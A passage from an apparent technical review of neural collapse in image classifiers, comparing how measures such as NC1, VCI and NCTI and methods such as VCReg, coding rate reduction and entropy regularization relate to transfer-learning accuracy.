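| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1 |

A batch of 256 images contained only about 2.6 images per class, which puts the predicted threshold near 0.39. The measured variance started to rise noticeably around that point, but at α = 0.5 it was about five times the formula's value. The theory assumes that every batch contains equal numbers of each class, which is true of the CIFAR-10 runs but not necessarily of these runs.

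Moderate variance gave the best transfer, but almost complete collapse was only 1.1 points worse, while training without labels was 6 points worse. The pattern was similar with five labelled images per class, where accuracy was 68.5% at α = 0, 69.0% at 0.5 and 61.8% at 1. In object detection with fine-tuning, results at α = 0 and α = 0.2 were practically equal.

Lee and colleagues measured variance at the output of a two-layer projector and discarded the projector before testing transfer, which probably explains why collapse did so little damage. They do not report accuracy on ImageNet-100, the source task, so the effect there is unknown.

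They also criticize the within-class term of Chen and colleagues. On its own, that term can make two images of dogs less similar than an image of a dog and one of a cat, because it never compares images from different classes. The ordinary label-free loss does not have this problem. In practice the difference in average transfer accuracy was small, with 68.8% for the loss of Chen and colleagues and 69.1% for the ordinary combination.

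The optimum in this theory does not group subclasses either, because all pairs of images within a class are equally similar. A beagle is no closer to another beagle than to a poodle. The right α allows subclasses to form, but the network and the augmentation still have to produce them.

### Variance-covariance regularization

Contrastive terms compare pairs of images. A simpler approach is to penalize features that vary too little or duplicate one another. Entropy regularization is one method of this kind, and variance-covariance regularization, or VCReg, is another. Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, adapted it from VICReg, a label-free method. Let C be the covariance matrix of D features over a batch. They add two penalties to the ordinary classification loss:

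variance penalty = (1/D) Σ max(0, 1 − √C_ii), summed over all features i

covariance penalty = (1/(D(D − 1))) Σ C_ij², summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The first penalty pushes the standard deviation of every feature up to at least 1, and the second makes the features uncorrelated. Each has its own adjustable weight.

In the earlier toy example, c = ±1 marks the animal and s = ±1 the breed. A backbone with features (c, 0) has a variance penalty of 0.5 because its second feature is constant. Copying the class into both features, as (c, c), removes that penalty but creates a covariance penalty of 1. With (c, s), both penalties are zero. The loss now favors using a second direction, but that direction could encode lighting just as well as breed.

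With many classes, the penalties don't necessarily prevent neural collapse, because they ignore labels and measure variation over all images together. ImageNet's 1,000 class means can vary in 999 directions. Even if every class has collapsed to a point, that is enough for 768 features to be uncorrelated with full variance, but not for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

Zhu and colleagues applied the penalties to the output of every network block. They pretrained three architectures on ImageNet and fitted linear probes for eight other datasets.

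| Backbone | Number of features | Average without VCReg (%) | Average with VCReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 768 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| ViT-Base-32 | 768 | 64.2 | 65.2 |

The ResNet-50 gained most, which is consistent with the count of directions, but the architectures and training recipes also differ in many other ways. Its baseline was also weak. VCReg raised its accuracy on Stanford Cars from 43.6% to 54.1%, but the plain softmax ResNet-50 of Kornblith and colleagues had reached 60.3%. Zhu and colleagues downloaded their baselines but trained the VCReg versions themselves, trying several penalty weights.

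The coarse-to-fine results are stronger evidence that VCReg keeps subclasses distinct. A small ConvNeXt pretrained on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 reached a probe accuracy on the 100 fine classes of 60.7% without VCReg and 72.9% with it. On five groupings of ImageNet classes, the gains were 4.9 to 9.7 percentage points. VCReg also reduced collapse in a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, raising the CDNV from 0.28 to 0.56.

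The method also seems to improve what earlier layers compute, so less collapse at the last layer may not be the main reason for the better transfer. When Zhu and colleagues applied the penalties only to the last features of a small ConvNeXt, accuracy on Cars was 39.6%. Applying them to every block raised it to 48.1%.

Zhu and colleagues say such penalties modestly improve performance on the source task, but they give no ImageNet accuracy for the supervised networks, which had no projector. In label-free training, they combined VCReg with a projector, placing the original loss after the projector and the penalties inside the backbone. For SimCLR, average transfer accuracy rose from 60.1% to 61.6%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same (67.2% and 67.1%). The penalties can therefore improve transfer even when the network has a projector.

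### A subspace for each class

Maximal coding rate reduction is a training objective that aims to spread each class's features over a subspace rather than collapse them to a point. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) proposed it, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents it as a way to make features discriminative and diverse.

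The objective rests on the coding rate, which estimates how much information it takes to store a feature vector with an error of about ε. For m feature vectors of length d, the columns of a matrix Z, *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2026) gives it as

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ )

The determinant multiplies one factor for each direction, so the rate is high when the features vary strongly in many directions. Training maximizes the rate for all images together minus the average rate within classes, with the scale of the features fixed:

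rate reduction = R(all images) − Σ (share of images in class c) × R(class c), summed over all classes

The second term penalises variation within a class, but that variation also raises the first term, and can raise it by more than the penalty. In the example of the four breeds, let d = 4 and ε = 0.5. If all dogs lie at one point and all cats at another, at right angles to it, the rate reduction is log 9 − ½ log 17 = 0.78. If each breed has its own direction, it is 2 log 5 − log 9 = 1.02, so the objective is higher when the breeds are kept apart. This advantage depends on the required error ε being small. At ε = 1, the two arrangements score almost the same (0.29).

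According to the main theorem, which *ReduNet* (2021) restates, different classes occupy perpendicular subspaces at the optimum. The features of each class vary in as many directions as allowed, with equal variance in all of them except possibly the one with the least variance. This holds if ε is small and the subspaces together fit in the d available dimensions.

This arrangement is also compatible with the weaker form of collapse that Luthra and colleagues propose. In the example with four perpendicular breeds, beagles and poodles lie at the same point along the line between the dog and cat centres. The directional CDNV is therefore zero, as it would be after full collapse, while the ordinary CDNV is 0.5. A few labels could still be enough to locate the line between the classes, and a probe for breeds would have a direction along which to separate them.

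The main difficulty is that a dataset with many classes leaves few dimensions for each. Ten classes could each have 51 directions in a space of 512, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have only two each in the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The theorem also treats the features as free variables, so it does not determine which differences within a class fill those directions or what the source accuracy will be. The objective acts directly on the features that people would keep, so there is no projector.

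## Whether collapse on the training classes predicts transfer

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they measured it on different images. Two research groups, for example, set different conditions for collapse and got compatible results, but Yang and colleagues summarize their papers, which are among the main ones, as opposites. In their summary, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found collapse only on the training set, while Galanti and colleagues found that it extends to test images and new classes.

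For a network trained to tell dogs from cats, there are at least four sets of images on which to compare the variance within classes with the variance between them:

| Images | Example | What a low ratio means |
|---|---|---|
| Source training images | The dog photographs used in training | The network has fitted its training set |
| New images of source classes | Other photographs of dogs | The network recognizes dogs in general |
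| New classes at the same level of detail | Horses and sheep | The features already separate animals with no label in training |
| Subclasses of source classes | Beagles and poodles | The features already separate breeds |

Neural collapse in the original sense concerns only the source training images. A target task needs a low ratio on its own classes, such as horses and sheep, or beagles and poodles. A low ratio can therefore be a bad sign for transfer when measured on the source images but a good sign when measured on the target images.

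### Training images and new images of the same classes

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran defined collapse separately for training and test images. Their definitions fix a training set of n images in k classes and let the number of training steps grow without limit:

- Training-set collapse means that the features of all training images in a class converge to one point, with a different point for each class.
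- Weak test-set collapse means that the features of a new image converge to one of k points, which need not be the point for its own class.
- Strong test-set collapse means that they converge to the point for the image's most probable class.

Both forms of test-set collapse must hold for every training set size n. This makes the strong form practically impossible, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier. The weak form is possible in principle, because layers added to any trained classifier could replace its features with its decision, so that the features take only k values. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because it would have to map a continuous range of images to only k points.

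Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps and computed the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. For the weak form, they replaced the class means with the centres of k clusters among the test features. The ratio often fell close to zero on training images but never became negligible on test images, so collapse occurred only on the training set.

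The two ratios can even move in opposite directions. In the CIFAR-10 runs where more data raised within-class variance on training images, it lowered that variance on test images. Whether more data appears to weaken or strengthen collapse therefore depends on which ratio is measured. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran also warn against treating the lower test variance as the cause of better test accuracy. A network whose test features scatter widely makes erratic decisions, so lower test error almost requires lower test variance.

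Their objection to Galanti and colleagues concerns the limit as training continues. Suppose the test ratio settles at 0.3 with 500 images per class and at 0.1 with 5,000. Galanti and colleagues could cite this as evidence that collapse extends to new images, because the ratio is small and shrinks with more data. By the definitions above, it is not collapse, because more training never brings the ratio to zero at a fixed n. The objection is correct about the word "collapse", but it does little to weaken the argument for learning from few labels, which requires only a small variance.

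Theory also suggests that the amount of data matters. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives an upper bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the whole population. This bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images per class, as do the corrections in Galanti and colleagues' bound.

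The random-label experiments showed that collapse on training images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that approximate collapse and low test error occur together if the classes are well separated in the input data. This separation makes both possible, so the result gives no reason to think that one causes the other.

### Collapse on new classes

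Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison on target data. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with five levels of data augmentation and five strengths of adversarial training, which trains on images altered slightly to mislead the network. They froze the networks and fitted linear probes for four target tasks: CIFAR-10, aircraft models, textures, and cat and dog breeds. Networks with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 had higher probe accuracy on all four tasks, and the relation was nearly linear.

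For three of those tasks, however, CIFAR-10 is not the target data. When Li and colleagues measured NC1 on each task's own images, its link to accuracy became less apparent. They suggest this is because NC1 is insensitive when its values are large. But if accuracy depended on how tightly the target classes cluster, the link should be strongest on the task's own data. NC1 on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect the general quality of a CIFAR-100 network, which would also affect its accuracy on other tasks.

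The link on a task's own data was clear in several other comparisons:

- Among public ImageNet networks (ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2), those with lower NC1 on a target dataset had higher probe accuracy on it.
- In few-shot tests on CIFAR-FS and Mini-ImageNet, accuracy also rose as NC1 on the new classes fell, although there were only three architectures per dataset.
- Within a single ResNet-34 or vision transformer, the layers with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 gave better probes. Accuracy followed NC1 more closely than it followed depth, so NC1 could help people choose which layer to reuse.

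### Whether the target-side result is a restatement

Low NC1 on target labels means the target classes form tight, well-separated groups. A linear probe succeeds when classes are separable, so we may learn little new from the correlation.

For one measure of collapse, the overlap is exact. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, propose the variability collapse index, or VCI:

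VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

Here Σ_T is the total covariance, Σ_W + Σ_B. The index is 0 at full collapse. Xu and Liu prove that the lowest loss a least-squares linear probe can reach on the same images is

½ − 1/(2K) − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/(2K)

With K classes and the usual rank of K − 1, this simplifies to VCI × (K − 1)/(2K). A probe that always gives the same output has a loss of (K − 1)/(2K), so VCI is the fraction of that loss that remains after fitting the best probe. Measuring VCI on target images is therefore equivalent to fitting a linear probe to them and measuring its training loss.

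NC1 is not identical to the probe's loss, but it does limit it. Let r = K × NC1/(K − 1), which is the average ratio of within-class to between-class variance over the K − 1 directions that separate the class means. A probe that uses only those directions already achieves

VCI ≤ r/(1 + r)

With ten classes and an NC1 of 0.1, r is 0.11 and VCI is at most 0.10. The best probe then removes at least 90% of the loss, for any network and any images.

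The reverse does not hold, because a high NC1 can be harmless. Xu and Liu give an example with two features, each with variance 1 within classes, where only the first differs between classes. Adding the second feature to the first doubles the within-class variance in the direction that separates the classes, so NC1 doubles. A linear probe can subtract the second feature again, so it performs as well as before. VCI stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, including this one.

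Li and colleagues anticipated the objection. They point out that a probe can overfit its training images, whereas NC1 on the same images still predicts accuracy on new ones. Their evidence comes from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Across several target datasets, lower NC1 went with higher test accuracy, while the probe's training accuracy showed no obvious relation to it. The point is fair, but training accuracy is a weak baseline because a probe with thousands of features can get nearly every training image right on easy and hard tasks alike. A better baseline would be the probe's accuracy on a few labelled images held back from training. The comparison also used one network and several datasets, so it shows which tasks are easy for CLIP rather than which networks transfer well.

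Other researchers had ranked networks by probe-like scores without reference to neural collapse. The H-score, which Bao et al. proposed in 2019, is the trace in Xu and Liu's formula. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) also describes a "Linear MSE" score, which uses a linear regression from the features to the target labels.

NC1 can still help compare networks when labels are scarce. If there are fewer images than features, a least-squares probe can usually fit every label exactly. VCI is then zero for every network and cannot rank them. NC1 still differs between networks because it measures variation only along the directions between class means. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) notes a related weakness of the H-score, which Ibrahim et al. found unreliable when the features greatly outnumber the target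 images.

So the target-side result is close to a restatement for the training images of the target task. It is an empirical finding only about how well their separability carries over to new images. The same is true of the bounds from Galanti and colleagues and from Luthra and colleagues once the variance on the new classes is known. It remains uncertain which source networks will produce separable target classes, and that question matters more for pretraining.

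### Fine-tuning that produces collapse on the target task

Li and colleagues also tried to improve transfer by increasing collapse on the target data. They conjectured that accuracy is best when fine-tuning collapses the last-layer features of the target training images as much as possible. Their method fine-tunes a single block in the middle or later part of the network, which changes only about 6% to 8% of the parameters. It also adds a skip connection from that block to the last layer, so that the classifier receives the sum of the two outputs. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with NC1 on the target training images in brackets.

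| Method | Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 44.8% (19.84) | 65.4% (18.40) | 90.9% (1.49) |
| One block fine-tuned | 72.0% (2.71) | 79.1% (3.44) | 92.0% (0.56) |
| One block with skip connection | 72.6% (1.23) | 79.0% (2.40) | 92.1% (0.39) |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 83.5% (0.25) | 79.6% (0.06) | 86.3% (0.12) |

The aircraft results fit the conjecture. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the whole network cut NC1 from 2.40 to 0.06, but accuracy rose by only half a point. On Pets, the most collapsed network was the least accurate, and did worse than a plain linear probe.

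We should expect this once fine-tuning begins, because the target images become training images and a network can collapse them by memorizing them. NC1 after fine-tuning therefore mostly measures how closely the network has fitted its new training set, whereas NC1 on a frozen network's target features measures what pretraining achieved. In line with this, Li and colleagues found that when there were very few target images, fine-tuning the whole network did worse than a linear probe, while fine-tuning one block did much better.

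### Collapse on source images

On source images, the relation is the opposite. For the CIFAR-100 networks from their augmentation and adversarial training experiment, Li and colleagues compared NC1 on CIFAR-100 with probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. Higher source NC1, meaning less collapse, was associated with better transfer until NC1 reached about 1.0. Beyond that, the correlation disappeared.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with cross-entropy, squared error and the supervised contrastive loss, using projectors of one to three layers. More projector layers gave higher source NC1 and better transfer, although the improvement levelled off at three layers. The threshold was different in this experiment, as the correlation between source NC1 and transfer continued beyond an NC1 of 2.0.

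A comparison of losses with a ResNet-18 shows the same trend over a wide range of NC1 values. Squared error gave a source NC1 of 0.001 and transferred worst, with 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy had an NC1 of 0.77 and reached 71.2%, and the supervised contrastive loss with a two-layer projector had an NC1 of 2.99 and reached 79.5%. When a single linear layer replaced that projector, NC1 was slightly higher than with cross-entropy (0.79) but accuracy was slightly lower (69.9%), so small differences in NC1 do not reliably predict transfer. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the backbone of a small vision transformer had a higher source NC1 than its projector and a lower error on new datasets.

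Transfer cannot keep improving as NC1 rises. Li and colleagues point to a network with random weights, whose features vary a great deal within each class but barely distinguish one class from another. Its NC1 is very high, and it transfers poorly. NC1 is a ratio that rises both when a network keeps more detail about each image and when it fails to separate the classes, so a high value could come from either.

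Li and colleagues say that the turning point is generally hard to locate, which seriously limits the practical use of source NC1. At a source NC1 of 1.5, reducing collapse further helped in one of their setups and not in the other. They caution that these experiments were small and that the results may not hold in general.

A more basic problem is that any measure that uses only source images gives each network a single number, and so ranks networks in the same order for every target task. But the right order depends on the task. Kornblith and colleagues' softmax features, for example, were the best for car models but the worst for the ImageNet classes. Yoo and colleagues also found that unseen classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes, and that adding training classes helped only if they were related to the unseen ones.

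Source NC1 is also a poor indicator of subclass structure. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with merged CIFAR-10 classes, NC1 on the merged labels showed ordinary neural collapse, even though differences still separated the original classes.

### NCTI and VCI

Two research groups have turned these observations into scores for predicting transfer. In *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) propose the neural collapse transferability index (NCTI), which they compute on the target task. Xu and Liu compute VCI on the source task. A network that transfers well should be close to collapse on the target task, as measured by NCTI, but far from collapse on the source task, as measured by VCI.

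NCTI is the sum of three terms, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the networks under comparison:

- The variability term is higher when the class probabilities computed for images of one target class vary less.
- The geometry term is the sum of the singular values of the feature matrix, which tends to be higher when the features use more directions.
- The nearest-centre term is the average probability that a simple classifier based on class centres gives to the correct class.

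Wang, Luo and colleagues used NCTI to predict how 11 supervised ImageNet networks would rank after fine-tuning on 11 datasets. The rank correlation, weighted toward the top networks, averaged 0.726, compared with 0.663 for the best earlier method. For networks pretrained without labels, the figures were 0.719 and 0.708.

The variability term, the closest of the three to NC1, contributed least. Used by itself, the geometry term ranked supervised networks best, and it is higher when features spread over many directions. A high NCTI therefore partly indicates less dimensional collapse, even though the index is named after neural collapse.

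When they computed the terms on a sample of ImageNet instead, the variability term changed sign. Networks with more variation within the source classes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.725. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on source images. The full NCTI had almost the same correlation even though it uses the target data, which should make us suspicious of the benchmark.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, explain how this can happen. The usual benchmark contains large and small versions of the same architectures, and the large ones perform best on nearly every dataset. A fixed ranking that put the largest networks first and used no data had an average correlation of 0.91 on six datasets. The best of the six published scores they tested reached 0.57. They did not test NCTI, but it was developed on the same kind of benchmark.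 When they removed the largest ResNets and DenseNets, none of the scores was reliable across datasets. Li and colleagues' comparison of public ImageNet networks may have the same weakness. On medical images, *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) found that two of the earliest scores, LEEP and NLEEP, outperformed NCTI.

Xu and Liu kept model size fixed by training one architecture, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different settings. They varied the softmax temperature in one set of runs, and in the other they added a penalty on the similarity between images of the same class, which pushes their features apart. They then fitted linear probes for ten datasets and averaged the log-odds of a correct answer.

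| Training setting | NC1 | Within-class variance / between-class variance | VCI | Transfer (average log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 0.796 | 1.445 |
| Temperature 0.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.755 | 1.441 |
| Temperature 1 (ordinary softmax) | 11.5 | 1.6 | 0.720 | 1.375 |
| Similarity penalty 2.5 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.722 | 1.282 |
| Similarity penalty 5 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 0.710 | 1.174 |
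| Similarity penalty 10 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 0.665 | 1.008 |

In the penalty runs, the strongest penalty raised the variance ratio to six times its ordinary value, but transfer became much worse. So more variation within source classes is not enough to make features transfer well. The network can probably satisfy the penalty by spreading out image features in ways unrelated to the images' content. Ranking these networks by NC1 or the variance ratio gives the wrong order for transfer, while VCI falls along with transfer.

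VCI predicts transfer better than the other measures here, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 11 networks of one architecture, and VCI does not correctly rank runs from one set against runs from the other. A penalty of 2.5 gives a slightly higher VCI than ordinary softmax but clearly worse transfer. Xu and Liu also subtracted the log-odds of ImageNet accuracy from their transfer score. This adjusted score falls by 0.21 between temperatures 0.1 and 1, but about two thirds of the fall comes from better ImageNet accuracy and only one third from worse accuracy on the new tasks.

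Xu and Liu also report that collapse happens on test images, which seems to contradict Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran. Their evidence is that, as training proceeds, VCI falls on test images as well as on training images. But VCI can fall without converging to zero, and in the ImageNet runs they list, it was still between 0.67 and 0.80 even on training images. In one ImageNet run, the variance within classes fell along the directions that separate the class means and rose in all other directions, so whether that network was collapsing depends on which directions the measure includes.

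### An experiment that could decide the question

A good test would use many networks with the same architecture and source dataset and nearly equal source accuracy. Researchers could vary the temperature, projector depth, augmentation and similarity penalty, which change collapse in different ways. For each network, they would compute NC1 and VCI on source training images, new images of the source classes, new classes and subclasses. They would then measure probe accuracy on separate test images for target classes that overlap with the source classes, resemble them, differ from them or subdivide them.

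If collapse on the source classes predicts transfer, a relation fitted to some networks should predict the transfer accuracy of the others, including those trained with a setting not used in the fit. The penalty runs suggest that NC1 would fail this test. A source-side measure might still predict transfer within one kind of target task, with one relation for target classes that overlap the source classes and another for unfamiliar classes.

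Researchers could use the same networks to test whether NC1 on the target data measures more than separability. They would compute NC1 and the cross-validated accuracy of a linear probe on the same small set of labelled target images, then use both to predict accuracy on new images. If NC1 adds nothing once the probe's result is known, it is only a quick way to measure separability. If networks with equal probe results but lower NC1 do better on new images, the geometry of collapse matters beyond its link to separability.

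## Whether collapse causes poor transfer or only accompanies it

Even if a measure of collapse predicted transfer perfectly, that would not show that collapse causes poor transfer. Most of the evidence compares layers of one network, checkpoints of one training run, or networks trained in different ways, and in each case other things change along with collapse.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.60 between NC1 and the error of linear probes on new datasets across the layers of a VGG17. Lower NC1 means more collapse, so more collapsed layers tended to transfer worse. But the most collapsed layers are also the deepest. Training has adapted them most closely to the source classes, and they keep less detail about where things are in the image. Any of these differences could also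 make a layer transfer badly.

Comparing checkpoints has the same problem, because later ones have had more training, often at a lower learning rate. A more collapsed network can also transfer better than a less collapsed one. In the same paper, the backbone of ViT-Small, a vision transformer, was more collapsed than that of the smaller ViT-Tiny (NC1 of 1.6 versus 5.8) but had a slightly lower error on new datasets (51.1% versus 52.6%). The larger network probably learned better features for reasons unrelated to collapse.

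To find out whether collapse causes poor transfer, researchers have to change collapse and keep everything else the same. A few studies have changed it deliberately, but none has held everything else fully constant.

### A spread-out backbone and a collapsed projector

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tried to reduce collapse in the backbone and increase it in a projector head of the same network. They trained the network on ImageNet-100 (about 127,000 training images in 100 classes), then fitted linear probes for eight target datasets: CIFAR-100, flowers, birds, aircraft, pets, STL-10, ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and NINCO (photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes).

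To keep the backbone's features apart, they added entropy regularization to the cross-entropy loss. For a batch of N images, the penalty is

penalty = −(1/N) Σ log(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

with all feature vectors rescaled to length 1. A batch of 512 images contains about five from each class, so the nearest neighbour is usually an image of the same class. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.05. If every nearest-neighbour distance halves, the loss therefore rises by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, however small the distances already are. Exact collapse would make the loss infinite.

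The name comes from differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. It falls to minus infinity when every class shrinks to a point, but also when the features lose all variation in just one direction. The penalty therefore tends to counteract dimensional collapse as well as variability collapse. In small runs on ten ImageNet classes, the effective rank of the backbone's features ended near ten without the penalty and higher with it. If the penalty improves transfer, the reduction in either kind of collapse could be responsible.

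The projector has two layers, which expand the backbone's 512 features to 2,048 and then reduce them to 512. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan set its weights to the pattern of a simplex ETF, froze them, and rescaled the output to length 1. They designed it to produce collapsed features for detecting unfamiliar images, whereas most projectors are meant to improve transfer from the backbone. The table gives the average errors over the eight target datasets.

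| Network and layer | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 backbone | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18 backbone | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet18 projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny backbone | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In every network, the more collapsed layer transferred worse but was better for detecting unfamiliar images. This still compares a shallower layer with a deeper one, so it has the same weakness as the correlation across layers. The projector's probe may also have been at a disadvantage. For convolutional layers, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan averaged the features over each quarter of the image, which gives a probe four numbers per channel. The projector's output has no spatial layout, so its probe probably had only a quarter as many inputs.

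### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier assigns one of its training classes to any image, even one that belongs to none of them. To flag such images, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan used an energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores and tends to be higher for familiar images. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet-100 test images. The detection error is the share of images from other datasets that it also accepts.

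Tight clusters should make detection easier because they leave large empty regions between the classes, where unfamiliar images can stand out. Transfer requires different kinds of unfamiliar image to land in different places. A network could in principle do both, by placing all unfamiliar images far from the known clusters while keeping new bird species apart from one another. The trade-off in the table therefore holds for these networks but is not logically necessary.

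Detection was also poor in absolute terms. A score unrelated to familiarity would give an error of 95%, and an ordinary VGG17 had an error of 94.9%. The collapsed projector reduced this to 65.1%, so it still accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. It was reasonable to accept some of them, because the pets dataset includes boxers and Chihuahuas, which are also ImageNet-100 classes.

Collapse alone does not explain the improvement in detection. A frozen one-layer projector was slightly more collapsed (NC1 of 0.38) than a two-layer one, but its detection error was 87.4%. Freezing the final classifier as a simplex ETF reduced the projector's NC1 to 0.09, but detection error rose from 65.1% to 69.5%.

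### What produced the better transfer

Comparing the backbone with the last layer of an ordinary network is more informative, because people would normally reuse the features from either one. In VGG17, the complete method lowered the average transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9%. In ResNet18, it lowered the error from 49.4% to 47.7%, but most of the gain came from the flowers dataset, and the error on CIFAR-100 rose by almost four points. In ViT-Tiny, the error barely changed, from 52.68% to 52.63%, although NC1 more than doubled from 2.47 to 5.77. The range of gains given in the paper's text, 1.70 to 7.69 points, excludes the ViT-Tiny result.

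Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also replaced batch normalization in the convolutional networks with group normalization and weight standardization, which rescales the weights of each filter. After training, batch normalization uses stored averages from the source images instead of batch statistics. Group normalization computes its statistics separately for each image, over groups of channels.

This change could help transfer for reasons unrelated to class clusters. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on source images, but its mean shifts to −3 on target images. Normalizing with stored averages does not correct the shift, so a ReLU then sets about 99.9% of the values to zero. The channel can no longer distinguish the target images, even if the source classes have not collapsed. Group normalization can correct a shift that affects a whole group of channels.

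Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also trained versions of the VGG17 that each changed one part of the method. The table orders these versions by how collapsed the backbone was.

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 of backbone | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5 |
| Without entropy regularization | 1.31 | 44.6 |
| With batch normalization | 1.40 | 52.0 |
| One-layer projector | 1.67 | 45.4 |
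| Complete method | 2.18 | 41.9 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.6 |
| Wider projector | 2.34 | 43.3 |
| Entropy regularization doubled | 2.86 | 42.6 |
| Frozen ETF classifier | 3.79 | 57.4 |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.4 |

Switching from batch to group normalization raised NC1 by 0.77 and lowered the transfer error by 10.1 points. Adding entropy regularization raised NC1 slightly more, by 0.87, but lowered the error by only 2.7 points. If NC1 controlled transfer, these similar increases should have lowered the error by similar amounts. So most of group normalization's benefit probably does not come from reduced collapse.

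How much the other parts of the method contributed depends on whether the ordinary network used batch or group normalization. The paper says only that this network lacked the penalty and the projector. If it used batch normalization, as is common, adding the penalty and projector raised the error by 2.4 points, and switching to group normalization more than offset the increase. If it already used group normalization, the penalty and projector produced the whole 7.7-point gain. The ViT-Tiny result fits the first possibility better. Vision transformers ordinarily use layer normalization, which already works on each image separately, so there was no batch normalization to replace.

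Across all ten versions, the rank correlation between NC1 and transfer error is only −0.30. The versions with squared error and with a frozen classifier both had less collapsed backbones than the complete method, yet transferred at least 15 points worse. Among the six versions that certainly share group normalization, cross-entropy and a trainable classifier, the correlation is −0.77. We would expect this pattern if collapse does some harm that larger influences can hide. Even among these six, the error was only about five points lower when NC1 was ten times higher (13.95 rather than 1.31).

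The effect of entropy regularization was also uneven. With 100 source classes, results improved by 12 points on the flowers dataset and by an average of 1.4 points on the other seven. The paper gives a single value for each version, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

The penalty helped more when there were only ten source classes. In a VGG17 without a projector, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 steadily lowered the transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0%, while the source error rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that spreading out the features improves transfer. The larger benefit with ten classes also fits the K − 1 limit on directions, which is much tighter with ten classes than with 100. But the penalty affects both kinds of collapse, so the benefit may come from the additional directions rather than from greater variance within classes.

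### What strengthens the tunnel effect

Another approach is to vary the conditions of training and measure how much useful information the last layers lose. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, 52 of them on ImageNet-100 and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They fitted 8,604 linear probes to the networks' layers, using the source dataset and eight target datasets for each network.

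Their main measure is target accuracy at the last layer before the classifier, as a percentage of target accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last reaches 45%, the network retains 75%. The tunnel effect was strong (less than 80% retained on average) in 39 networks, medium in 13, weak in 8 and negligible in 4.

They compared matched pairs of results and reported the effect size as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. They counted an absolute value of at least 0.147 as small, 0.33 as medium and 0.474 as large.

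| Change | Accuracy retained (%) | Cliff's delta (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data augmentation | 64.3 to 78.4 | 0.370 |
| Removing early pooling in VGG | 64.9 to 84.4 | 0.531 |
| VGG with 17 layers instead of 11 | 89.2 to 69.4 | 0.539 |
| First filter 7 pixels wide instead of 3 | 76.7 to 66.7 | 0.306 |
| 168 parameters per training image instead of 75 | 87.2 to 62.8 | 0.680 |

The comparisons of augmentation, pooling and depth are fairly well controlled. The last two rows are less so because they compare different architectures. One compares a 3-pixel filter in a VGG with a 7-pixel filter in a ResNet-18. The other compares an 11-layer VGG with a ResNet-34, which has more parameters per image but is also much deeper.

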